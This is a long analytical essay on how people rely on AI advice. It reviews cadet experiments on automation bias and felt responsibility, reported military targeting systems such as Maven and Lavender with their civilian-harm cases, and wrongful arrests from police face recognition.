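*What is Human in Judgment?* gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and algorithm aversion. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and the researchers think this may have helped but say they cannot prove it.

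Other explanations are possible. The cadets were all at one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit. They answered almost two years after Horowitz and Kahn had written up the public's results, and chatbots became much more familiar in between. Cadets also lack the experience that may have taught officers to trust or distrust particular systems. According to the study, surveys by Lushenko and Sparrow found that some military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Such surveys record what people think they ought to do with AI, which may differ from what they do in practice.

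AI advice can also influence people's judgement after they stop receiving it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had volunteers classify images in a simulated medical task with the help of a supposed AI that made systematic errors. When the volunteers later worked without it, they kept making the same kind of error. If an army withdrew a faulty targeting system, its analysts might therefore continue to make the system's errors. Their unaided judgement would also be a poor standard for identifying the system's mistakes.

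### Advice on moral choices

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied advice on a question with no right answer, unlike the questions in the experiments described so far. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

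The cadets then considered an imaginary war and chose among five options. These ranged from one in which all the soldiers and no civilians would die, about 6 million people, to one in which all the civilians and no soldiers would die, about 4 million people. After each cadet chose, the assistant recommended in writing the option with the fewest total deaths. The cadet chose again, received the opposite advice, to protect civilians even if more people died overall, and then made a final choice.

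Thirty cadets changed their choice after the first piece of advice. The rate was almost the same for the robot (20 of 41) as for the human (10 of 21), although with groups this small, a difference of 20 percentage points could easily go undetected. Twenty-eight of those 30 cadets changed again after the opposite advice. By the end, 19 cadets were more protective of civilians than they had been at the start, and one was less protective.

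No more than 8 per cent of the cadets' explanations at either stage amounted to "just following" the assistant. Many who had moved towards the advice gave its reasoning as their own, writing that their new choice meant the fewest deaths. Others rejected the source outright. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and another, who had a human assistant, wrote, "He's an idiot." An officer asked by an inquiry why he approved a strike may likewise sincerely give reasons that came from the software.

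The experiment had no group that received no advice, so we can't tell how many cadets would have changed their minds just because someone asked them again. All the cadets also heard the two recommendations in the same order. A cadet who got opposite advice from the same assistant a few minutes later may well have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

A dissertation by Wolff partly supports the main result. Across nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, AI and human advice had about the same influence. Advice to respect moral rules shifted people's choices, but advice to do whatever saved the most lives had little effect. This fits the cadets' final choices better than their first reaction. It also suggests that people resist some kinds of moral advice more than others, whoever gives it.

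### How responsible people feel

People who take a machine's advice may feel less responsible for what they do with it. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) tested this in a pilot study with 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who played drone operators looking at a radar grid. If an enemy was present and a cadet held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy but might also kill allies nearby. With 20 allies nearby who each had a 30 per cent chance of dying, for example, an attack would kill six of them on average, one more than holding fire. The researchers compared these morally hard trials with easy ones, in which there was either no enemy or no ally at risk.

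Each cadet worked with three levels of assistance. At the lowest level, the screen only marked the area around the enemy. The second level added a coloured scale showing the risk to allies, and the third replaced that scale with a recommendation to attack or not. After each block of trials, cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from -100 to 100.

The cadets' average rating of their own responsibility was 84 with the lowest level of assistance, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The difference between the last two could have been due to chance, but both were clearly lower than the first. The cadets felt less responsible with the risk scale even though it recommended nothing and only summarised information they could have worked out from the grid. The recommendations had little effect on what the cadets did, and the rate of attacks did not change measurably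 with the level of assistance.

People may give ratings that make them look good, so the researchers also used an indirect measure of the "sense of agency", the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. When people act voluntarily, the time between the action and its effect seems shorter to them than it really is, which psychologists call intentional binding. The cadets pressed a key to confirm each decision, heard a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and estimated the delay. The score is the average real delay minus the cadet's average estimate, and a higher score indicates a stronger sense of agency. For example, if the real delays average 500 milliseconds and a cadet's estimates average 353, the score is 147.

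The level of assistance made no detectable difference on this measure. The score was lower in the morally hard trials (119) than in the easy ones (about 146), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that cadets may have distanced themselves from decisions that could kill allies. But they also found that their program did not guarantee an equal mix of short and long delays in each type of trial. If the hard trials happened to include more long delays, that alone would have lengthened the cadets' estimates and lowered the score.

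A later experiment from the same research programme, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), varied how aggressive or conservative the AI's advice was. Cadets again played drone operators weighing the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. One type of trial was morally hard and two were easier. The cadets worked without an AI in one block and with an "aggressive" or "conservative" AI in the other two.

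The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in the hard trials, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. Because this happened with the conservative AI too, it can't be explained only by people disowning decisions when a machine has urged them to attack. The indirect measure gave the opposite result from the pilot, with a stronger sense of agency in the morally hard trials.

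Agency rose in hard trials compared with easy ones, while responsibility fell in blocks with AI compared with the block without it. These are different comparisons, so the results don't contradict each other. A cadet could feel strongly that he was the one pressing the key in a difficult case and still think that the machine shared responsibility for the choice.

The two measures may also measure different things. Intentional binding concerns the link between a keypress and a tone half a second later. A rating of responsibility is a considered judgement that takes account of the situation and who else contributed. Salatino and colleagues point to earlier research in which the two diverged. The rating seems more relevant to accountability, since an officer would be questioned about responsibility for a decision.

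Direct orders do affect the indirect measure. In *Only giving orders?*, people pressed a key that could give someone else an electric shock. They estimated longer delays when another person had ordered the keypress than when they had chosen freely. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* used the same test with officer cadets who could obey or refuse such an order. The software in the Belgian pilot had no detectable effect on these estimates, perhaps because a recommendation leaves the choice open, but 31 cadets are too few to rule out an effect.

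If a machine did part of the work, a cadet who rates his responsibility at 59 instead of 84 may be describing the situation accurately. Feeling less responsible becomes dangerous if people check less as a result, or if they use the machine in order to feel that way. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* found signs of the second problem in an experiment where people decided how much money to give to someone else. Those who chose to involve an AI gave significantly less, and people who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. People who normally cared more about others involved the AI more often, perhaps because they had more guilt to avoid.

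### Whom observers blame

The judgement of outsiders matters because they sit on juries and disciplinary boards. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense. The intuitions of ordinary people can therefore influence who is held liable.

People are willing to hold software responsible. In traffic experiments, they have judged AI systems to be as responsible as humans, and in medical cases they have divided responsibility between an autonomous system and the clinician supervising it. This could do harm if observers then hold the people who built or bought the software less responsible.

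When a human and a machine both make mistakes, people tend to blame the human more. Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), asked people about imaginary accidents in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have, as the idea of the moral crumple zone would predict.

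Variant D of the clinic case has the same structure if the officer should have questioned the confidence figure. But a car crash is a different setting. Readers of an imaginary case also know from the start who made which error, while after a real strike the public may know only that an officer approved it.

Tossell and colleagues summarise research in which observers blamed humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful inaction, although the difference shrank when the robot seemed more human. An officer who fears blame may therefore have more reason to worry about a wrongful strike than about a missed target. Holbrook's participants showed a similar caution and were less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

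*Who is controlling whom?*, a paper based on experiments about the control of AI in security, warns that people who keep the final decision over an unpredictable system risk becoming "moral scapegoats" for its mistakes. It considers reversing the roles, so that an AI directs the operation and a human carries out the acts that may kill people. The argument for this is that it would connect the moral act more closely to a being capable of moral judgement. But a soldier who killed the wrong person while following a machine's directions would be an even easier scapegoat, because he would have pulled the trigger and had less say in the plan.

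### Ranked and filtered information

In nearly all of these experiments, participants receive a machine's advice about a single case that they can see, and they can compare it with their own opinion. This is closest to variant D, in which the officer sees a confidence figure for one building. It does not resemble variant B, in which the report about the clinic is 40th on a list, or variant C, in which the software never searches for that report.

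Researchers on automation bias distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The experiments above mostly measure errors of commission, but filters cause errors of omission. When software leaves out a report, the officer has no conflicting advice to respond to, so researchers cannot calculate how often he changes his answer. He may feel as confident as if the software had confirmed his judgement.

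The results on felt responsibility may not carry over either. Cadets who received a recommendation knew that a machine had contributed to the decision. An officer reading a list of intelligence reports selected by software might feel the decision is entirely his own, even if the software influenced it more than a recommendation would have.

Agarwal and colleagues come somewhat closer, because they varied how much of the AI's assessment people saw. In one condition, participants saw only one of three probabilities, which the researchers compare to a traffic light. They did as well as participants who saw the exact figure (72.5 per cent right against 72.3), which suggests that a coarse summary can be good enough. But the simplification removed detail only from the AI's assessment, and all participants could still look up whatever evidence they liked.

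*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports experiments in which undecided voters researched candidates with a search engine. Everyone had access to the same pages, but the order favoured one side. The biased order shifted voters' preferences by 20 per cent or more, and many participants did not notice the bias. Voters browsing for a few minutes have less training and less at stake than a targeting staff, but they were probably also under less time pressure.

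A military version would not be hard to design. Researchers could give officers the 45 reports from the clinic case and ten minutes to decide whether to approve the strike. Each officer would be randomly assigned to see the report about the clinic third, 40th or not at all, and half of each group could be told beforehand which databases the software had searched. The researchers would record how many officers approved the strike, and how many scrolled to the end, asked for more time or asked what the software had left out. They could then show the results to other officers and ask whom they would blame.

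## What is known of military systems in use

Armies publish little about how their officers use decision-support systems, so most of the evidence comes from journalists. A single news story may combine sources that are not equally reliable: an official statement, a named officer's account, an unnamed officer's tip and the reporter's own inference.

### Maven's detection models

Maven began in April 2017, when Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, approved a project to search drone video with AI. For $120,000, a startup had already trained a demonstration model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. These details come from *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Manson interviewed hundreds of people, and much of the public record on Maven depends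 on her work. Kraus acknowledges that the project's leaders may sometimes have given Manson a selective view.

In December 2017, the Project Maven team sent its first models to Somalia, where they examined video frame by frame and marked the objects they recognised. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the marks flickered on and off because the software would find an object in one frame and miss it in the next. It also marked far too much, and the analysts soon stopped using it. A Maven contractor then worked with them to adjust the display, and they began to find the software useful, although more than half of its detections were wrong. During one live raid, it detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

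Later models worked better, but how well depended on where they were used. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, the models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. An officer in the Philippines who knew only the Afghan figure would have been in the same position as the officer in variant D.

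The software could also be much faster than people. Just before one planned drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view, but only after 40 seconds. Maven detected the shepherd in less than a second when the military later tested it on the same video. This is good evidence that such software can protect civilians, but it comes from one video, and supporters of a project are more likely to tell a reporter about its successes than its failures.

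### Palantir's platform and who approves a target

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed after Google left the project in 2018, combines detections from AI models with other intelligence on one screen and lets the user act on them. According to Manson, Drew Cukor, who ran Maven until 2021, wanted to bypass the intelligence staff and deliver AI directly to the people running operations. Bypassing the staff saves time, but it may also remove a stage at which someone outside the operation could have questioned a detection.

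The platform has since gained language models, including Anthropic's Claude. According to the journalist Shashank Joshi, cited in Defense One (2026), Claude does not directly recommend targets but helps to coordinate the other models and modules. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that senior US officials have said the platform helped to choose targets and weapons in the 2026 war with Iran.

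A human commander still makes the final decision to strike. But when Manson visited the people developing the platform in 2023 and 2024, they identified six points where humans took part in their decision process. Computers were replacing humans at three of these points, and at another the human was becoming a supervisor. Military leaders often promise a "human in the loop", but Manson points out that official policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

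One officer described rapidly agreeing with the software: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He may have stopped thinking about what he was approving, or he may have approved quickly because the software had correctly labelled a long row of tanks.

Officials have said much more about Maven's speed than about its accuracy, and none of the claims below includes an error rate. Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then headed the intelligence agency that took over much of Maven, said that a team of 20 using it had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco found only that the team had matched the older cell, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. An official at Whitworth's agency told Manson that language models had made targeting five times as fast and would allow the United States to hit 5,000 targets a day.

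### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, published an analysis of US strikes in Somalia. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The first three rows of the table come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the investigation, and the last row is derived from them.

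| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of harmful strikes rose from roughly 9 of 64 to at least 31 of 153, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

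Maven was partly meant to find more targets, so it may have contributed to the number of strikes. But the rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration relaxed the requirement that US forces have near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. In 2016, according to The War Horse, the Obama administration had already widened the authority for strikes in Somalia to protect American and African troops. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes even without Maven.

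The "after" period, counted from Maven's arrival, also includes some time, perhaps months, when Maven had no effect on strikes because the analysts in Somalia had disconnected the first models.

Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the increase, and writes that the Pentagon's secrecy makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases. He also finds no evidence for supporters' claims that Maven reduces harm or makes targeting more accurate. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somali figures do not show whether Maven reduced harm, because civilian deaths might have risen further without it.

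The number of civilians killed in US operations in Somalia is disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that by February 2020, US Africa Command had admitted only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations there, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Airwars compiles its counts from outside the military, so they may include some deaths that US forces did not cause and miss others that nobody reported.

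### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the house near the Syrian village of Barisha where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, was hiding. Most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the house. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

The vehicle was a van carrying three men. Barakat Ahmad Barakat said that he and two friends had been working at an olive press and that the friends were driving him home. Helicopter fire killed his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

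General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said the van had "displayed hostile intent" and come towards his forces (NPR, 2020). A Pentagon review in June 2020 rejected Barakat's claim on the grounds that the men had ignored warning shots. NPR sued for the documents and described them in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). The warning shots landed 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, seconds before the strike. At 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. Yet the troops had already watched the van drive 165 metres towards them, which would have taken about 25 seconds at the same speed, and had not tried to turn it back.

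The official account had other weaknesses. A pilot had taken a second explosion as a sign that the van carried weapons, but the reviewers could not determine what had exploded. An analyst recommended adding a secret annex with any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it. The reviewers apparently never contacted Barakat. They noted that photographs of the van lacked metadata, the embedded record of a picture's time and place. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by a member of Airwars, objects that social-media companies routinely remove metadata. Airwars had found no request for metadata in about 1,300 earlier reviews.

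The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's reporting. In mid-2024, Central Command said it was "nearing the end" of the review and would make a final determination of whether the men were civilians, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024). Shabibi writes that the military never released the results.

If Manson's account is right, Maven worked as intended, because there was a vehicle on the road. If Barakat's is right too, the mistake was a human judgement that the vehicle was hostile. The detection may still have influenced that judgement, because soldiers who expect an attack during a raid may take an alert about a vehicle as a sign of danger, even though it gives no information about the people inside. Without Maven, the van might have driven past unnoticed, or the troops might have noticed it later and had even less time to decide. NPR's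 article on the Pentagon's documents does not mention Maven, so its readers in 2023 had no reason to ask about the system's role.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings as targets and its Lavender system proposes people, according to International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. Gospel reportedly produced targets so quickly that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory".

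The main public account of the Lavender system is *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, which is run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. Abraham's sources said that the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many of its chosen characteristics they matched, and that people with high scores became potential targets. At one point, the list reportedly had as many as 37,000 names. The sources also said that early in the war the army let officers adopt the list without checking why the system had chosen someone or examining the underlying intelligence. According to an extract published by Longreads (2024), one source spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure that the target was male. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

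At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. The check would also catch few mistakes. It could remove a woman the system had wrongly marked, but not a man it had marked because of the wrong phone or an innocent connection to a fighter.

According to the same sources, the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If this means 10 per cent of the people on the list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 had at most a loose connection to a militant group. If it means 10 per cent of everyone the system scored, the share of people wrongly listed could be much higher, as with the flagged list described earlier. The army added to the danger by usually bombing these men at home at night, with their families present.

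Abraham had six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence, according to The Conversation. The Guardian reported similar claims from the same six people, so its report does not independently confirm them. Fortune (2024) could not verify the claims.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one, but Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that it did not deny that Lavender exists. Both sides could be telling part of the truth if the army officially treats Lavender as one source among several and some analysts consulted little else. The army did not reply to detailed questions about its digital tools from the researchers for Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*. In March 2026, Airwars wrote that Israel had never officially acknowledged killing civilians in strikes that used AI to identify targets.

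### Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, American forces used Maven to find targets for Ukrainian forces to attack. By May 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was regularly sending Ukraine what it called "points of interest", which often gave a possible target's elevation, the time and a slightly imprecise location. According to Kraus, the Americans chose this name to avoid implying that they were fighting Russia. They sent 70 points on some days and 267 on the busiest. In the first weeks of the Iran war, the United States itself struck more than 267 targets a day on average.

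Many of these targets were military vehicles, such as tanks, which are recognisable by shape in a way that members of Hamas are not. The models still performed poorly in snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets. Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven was producing ten wrong detections for every square kilometre it assessed, though a wrong detection in an empty field may waste only ammunition.

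This arrangement divides responsibility between two states. If a strike hit civilians, the Americans could say they had only passed on information, and the Ukrainians could say they had relied on an ally with better intelligence. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps, later accepted that Maven was a weapons system, which makes the American excuse less convincing.

### What secrecy rules out

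The evidence on each case comes from a different mixture of sources.

| | Official statements | Named people | Unnamed people | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia | Two civilian casualties admitted by early 2020 | Colin Carroll, a Maven manager, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than other wars | Many of the local reports of harm | That Maven contributed to the increase |
| Barisha | The van showed hostile intent | Barakat says that he was going home from work | None for his claim | That the men would have lived without Maven's detection |
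| Gospel and Lavender | The army denies using AI to identify terrorists | None for the error rate or checking time | Six intelligence sources | How many people died because of wrong names |
| Ukraine | "Points of interest" | Donahue calls Maven a weapons system | Officials who spoke to Manson | How many strikes followed from the points |

Some gaps would remain even if every source were honest. Outsiders do not know how many recommendations officers rejected, and without that count they cannot tell careful review from automatic approval. The count alone would not be enough, however. Suppose two units each receive 100 proposed targets and approve 95. In the first, 95 are correct and the officers reject the 5 wrong ones. In the second, 80 are correct, and the officers approve all of these along with 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The second unit attacks 15 wrong targets despite having the same approval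 rate.

There is also no comparison group of similar strikes from the same period that did not use AI. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that the software's exact role in a particular use of force is difficult to identify without privileged access, and they treat published cases as signs of a trend.

An outside audit could help, but Maven has a classified budget and has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Even the military may not know what its software did. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that Maven had helped to identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies him as Abdul-Rahman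 al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. When reporters asked whether AI had played a part in his death, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that it had, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those Moore had described.

Airwars has examined hundreds of US reviews of civilian harm and says that the reviewers did not investigate the technology used in choosing targets. People told Manson that the Maven Smart System tags every piece of data so that investigators could trace it through the whole process. If that is true, the reviewers of al-Rawi's death could have checked what part the technology played in choosing the target, but did not.

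### Over-reliance or orders

Some of this evidence resembles the over-reliance that researchers have produced in experiments. An officer who says "Accept. Accept. Accept." or calls himself a stamp of approval seems to add little judgement of his own. But the participants in those experiments were free to ignore the machine, and in the main experiments they did not know how often it would be wrong. Abraham's sources describe officers who knew that Lavender made mistakes, spent seconds on each name and were not required to do more. Someone in command had decided that this was enough, and the same orders would have killed the same people if clerks had compiled the list with the same errors.

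Clerks could hardly have scored almost everyone in Gaza without software. Because software makes such long lists possible, it makes a commander's tolerance for mistakes far more dangerous, even if nobody trusts the software too much.

The American cases also provide only weak evidence that users rely too much on AI. In Somalia, analysts at first trusted Maven so little that they stopped using it, which was reasonable when most of its detections were wrong. The looser rules there applied to every strike, whether or not AI was involved. At Barisha, the disputed judgement was about the intentions of the men in the van, which Maven apparently did not assess.

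Commanders can also rely too much on software. A general who allows 20 seconds for a check because he has heard that the system is 90 per cent accurate may be making the same mistake as a trusting analyst, but his decision affects every name on the list. An army could test whether the main problem is the pace commanders set or officers' trust in the software by giving some officers ten minutes for each name and others 20 seconds. It would be the pace if those with more time caught many more of the errors, and trust if they approved the same wrong names. For now, the evidence pointing to commanders' choices is stronger, because sources describe the orders and rule changes directly, whereas outsiders can only infer over-reliance from how quickly officers approved names.

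## Police and intelligence work with ranked AI output

Police use of face recognition is better documented than military use of Maven or Lavender. Armies hold most of the records that would show how officers used those systems, while people wrongly arrested by police have sued and obtained the files. The task is also similar to target nomination, since software ranks photographs by how closely they resemble a suspect and a person picks one.

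### From image to arrest

A face recognition search begins with a "probe image", often a frame from a security camera. According to King (2023), in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, written for a man who was suing Detroit, the software finds the face, adjusts the image and turns the facial features into a mathematical description called a template. It compares this template with others already made from a database of photographs and gives each comparison a similarity score. The operator sees a list that starts with the highest score.

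Each company's algorithm scores photographs on its own scale, and the score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person. Some systems list only photographs that score above a threshold. Others list a fixed number of photographs, however low the scores are, so they produce candidates even if the culprit is not in the database.

Large databases also contain many lookalikes. The Michigan State Police system that King examined searched about 49 million images. If such a system wrongly matched only one stranger's photograph in a million, each search would still list about 49 strangers.

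An analyst compares the faces and may send one candidate to a detective as an "investigative lead". To get a warrant for that person's arrest, police in the United States must show a magistrate "probable cause", meaning reasonable grounds rather than mere suspicion. The independent check should happen after the lead is sent and before police request the warrant, using evidence that does not depend on the person's face, such as fingerprints, phone records or proof of where the person was.

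Detectives have often tested a facial recognition match by showing a witness a set of photographs. This is a weak check, because the software chose the candidate for looking like the culprit. A witness who guesses among six equally similar faces will pick an innocent suspect one time in six. The witness will probably pick the suspect more often than that if the software found the suspect's face among millions and a detective found the other five in a file.

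### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The state police searched for him with two face-matching programs, and each listed 243 candidates. An expired driving-licence photo of Robert Williams came ninth on one list and did not appear on the other. His current licence photo was in the same database, but neither program listed it. A separate search of an FBI system returned no candidates.

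The analyst rated the probe image "poor" and recorded that features including the hairline, ears, eyebrows and jaw were not visible. The analyst still chose Williams, and a supervisor approved the choice four minutes after receiving it.

The report sent to Detroit carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed for Williams, the report included neither the similarity score nor the other candidates. Without the lists, the detective could hardly have known that one program had ranked eight photographs above Williams's and the other had not listed him at all. He could have asked, but according to the complaint, nobody in his department did.

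A salesperson had spoken to the thief for about 25 seconds. The detective tried to show photographs to the shop's staff, but the company did not want them to have to appear in court. He turned to a security contractor who had only watched the video, and she picked Williams. The complaint alleges that the detective never checked where Williams was during the theft, when Williams was on his way home from work. It also alleges that the detective did not tell the magistrate about a number plate, unconnected to Williams, that police had linked to the suspect.

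Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. His lawsuit settled, so no court ruled on the allegations against the detective, but Detroit's police chief at the time had called the investigation "clearly sloppy".

In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) and to change its rules. The table compares Williams's account of his case with the rules in the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024).

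| Step | Williams's case | Rule since the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The detective received one name without the other candidates | Forms must record the image's quality and how many other photos of the person the search missed |
| Lineup | Police told the witness about the match and showed her six photos together | Police need independent evidence first, may not mention the match, and must show photos one at a time |
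| Warrant request | A sergeant in the timekeeping office approved it | The detective must document evidence other than the match and the lineup, and two supervisors must sign |
| Prosecution | The request mentioned a "hit" but not the poor image | The prosecutor receives the search forms if anyone faces charges |

The city also had to audit every case since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

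The form that records missed photos would have shown the prosecutor that the software failed to match the thief to Williams's current photo, which is a reason to doubt the match to his old one. The requirement for independent evidence matters more, though, because it would also stop a case in which the software gave a wrong match a high score.

The police may also be using the software much less. OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that searches have fallen by 91 per cent since 2023, but the source is a machine-written summary of news coverage. Fewer searches should mean fewer false leads, though perhaps also fewer solved crimes.

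### How many arrests, and what officers left undone

In 2024, the ACLU knew of at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States involving facial recognition. By 2026, Yu and Wessler had named fourteen people in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial*, and a Kentucky case not on their list brings the total to at least fifteen. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine by March 2026.

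Some of the arrests on the newer list took place years before they became widely known, so the rise does not prove that police have become more careless. The true number may be much higher, because a suspect who never learns about the search cannot complain about it. An error rate cannot be calculated from these counts alone, since it would also require the number of searches and correct leads.

These cases show which checks police skipped. Michael Oliver's arms were covered in tattoos that the suspect lacked. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In Nijeer Parks's case, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. At least four people lived far from the crime, and police apparently did not ask whether they could have been there. In at least seven cases, a witness picked the software's candidate from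 a lineup.

Police sometimes checked a suspect's whereabouts but allegedly ignored the result. They accused Robert Dillon, who lived in Fort Myers, Florida, of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that a search of number-plate cameras indicated his vehicles were not in the county around that time, and that the warrant application left this out.

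People have spent months in jail because of facial recognition mistakes. Christopher Gatlin was in jail for 17 months. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 for the police in Fargo, North Dakota, and she was in jail for about six months. She is suing the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million*.

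Most of the people on the list are Black. Studies have found higher false-match rates for people of colour, women, the young and the old, although Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups. Better algorithms would reduce false leads, but detectives could still fail to check alibis.

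### What the courts decided

In 2023 Detroit police were looking for a woman who seemed to have helped a man steal a car at gunpoint. A face search produced 73 candidates, and an analyst reduced them to one, Porcha Woodruff, though the court record does not show how. Two colleagues approved the lead, and the victim picked an eight-year-old photo of Woodruff from a lineup. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate then approved the warrant, but all three depended on what the detective had written.

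When the detective saw Woodruff in custody, she realised at once that police had the wrong woman, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant. But the detective could not simply release her, because the warrant was valid. Police released Woodruff that evening, and a hospital treated her for contractions. The charges remained in place for another 19 days.

Woodruff sued the detective and lost. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" in her *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2025). Woodruff had argued that a 15-minute drive to her house would have cleared her. Levy replied that Woodruff had cited no applicable law requiring an officer who did not know of evidence of innocence to investigate further. The detective did have a record of a tattoo on Woodruff's arm but had seen none on the woman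 in the video. Levy thought that omitting the tattoo might have been negligent, but found no proof that the omission was deliberate or reckless.

Levy did not decide whether the face match had tainted the lineup. The ACLU raised that argument as an outside adviser to the court, but Woodruff chose not to adopt it. Levy wrote that even if the argument had succeeded, the detective would probably have had qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a right already clearly established in law. Nobody had shown Levy an earlier case like this one. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

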